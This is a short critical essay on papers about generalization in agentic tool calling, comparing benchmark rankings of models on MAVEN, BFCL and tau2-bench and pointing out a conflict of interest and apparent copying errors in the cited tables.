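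*On Generalization in Agentic Tool Calling* reached a more pessimistic conclusion in October 2025, because most models scored below 50% on MAVEN's maths and physics problems. Ghugarkar, Bhat and colleagues developed the work further in *MAVEN* (2026). Two of the four authors work for CoreThink, whose agent system both papers promote. The later paper renames the system and reprints its 2025 results on seven established tests, so it doesn't replicate them.

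A low score on a hard test isn't enough to show that a skill fails to transfer. MAVEN also penalises models for breaking rules unrelated to maths, which require them to make only one tool call per response, do every calculation with a tool, and end with a fixed phrase. GPT-OSS-120B solved 48% of the problems but averaged 88.9 out of 100 from the LLM judge. Llama 4 Maverick solved 6% on its own and 54% when the researchers' system directed its steps, without further training. Much of its original failure therefore probably came from how it organised its work, although that is part of using tools well.

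Four models have scores on both BFCL's multi-turn tasks and MAVEN, and the two tests rank them in the same order:

| Model | BFCL V3, multi-turn | MAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 60.5% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 53.0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 33.5% | 32% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23.5% | 6% |

Two random rankings of four models would match exactly only about 4% of the time. This undermines the papers' claim that success on established benchmarks doesn't carry over, though four models are too few to show that it does.

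Ghugarkar and colleagues list seven models with scores on both BFCL's multi-turn tasks and tau2-bench's telecom tasks. GPT-5's rank differs most between the two. It came last on BFCL with 33.5% and first on the telecom tasks with 96.7%. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.7 without GPT-5 and close to zero with it. Most of these scores come from earlier reports, and the table isn't entirely reliable. Six models have the same airline and retail scores on the original tau-bench as on tau2-bench, which is probably a copying error.

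One possible explanation for GPT-5's results is that it asks questions, as GPT-5.4 seems to have done before Liu and Han told it not to. On BFCL, asking a question would often make it fail the turn, but on tau2-bench the simulated customer can answer.
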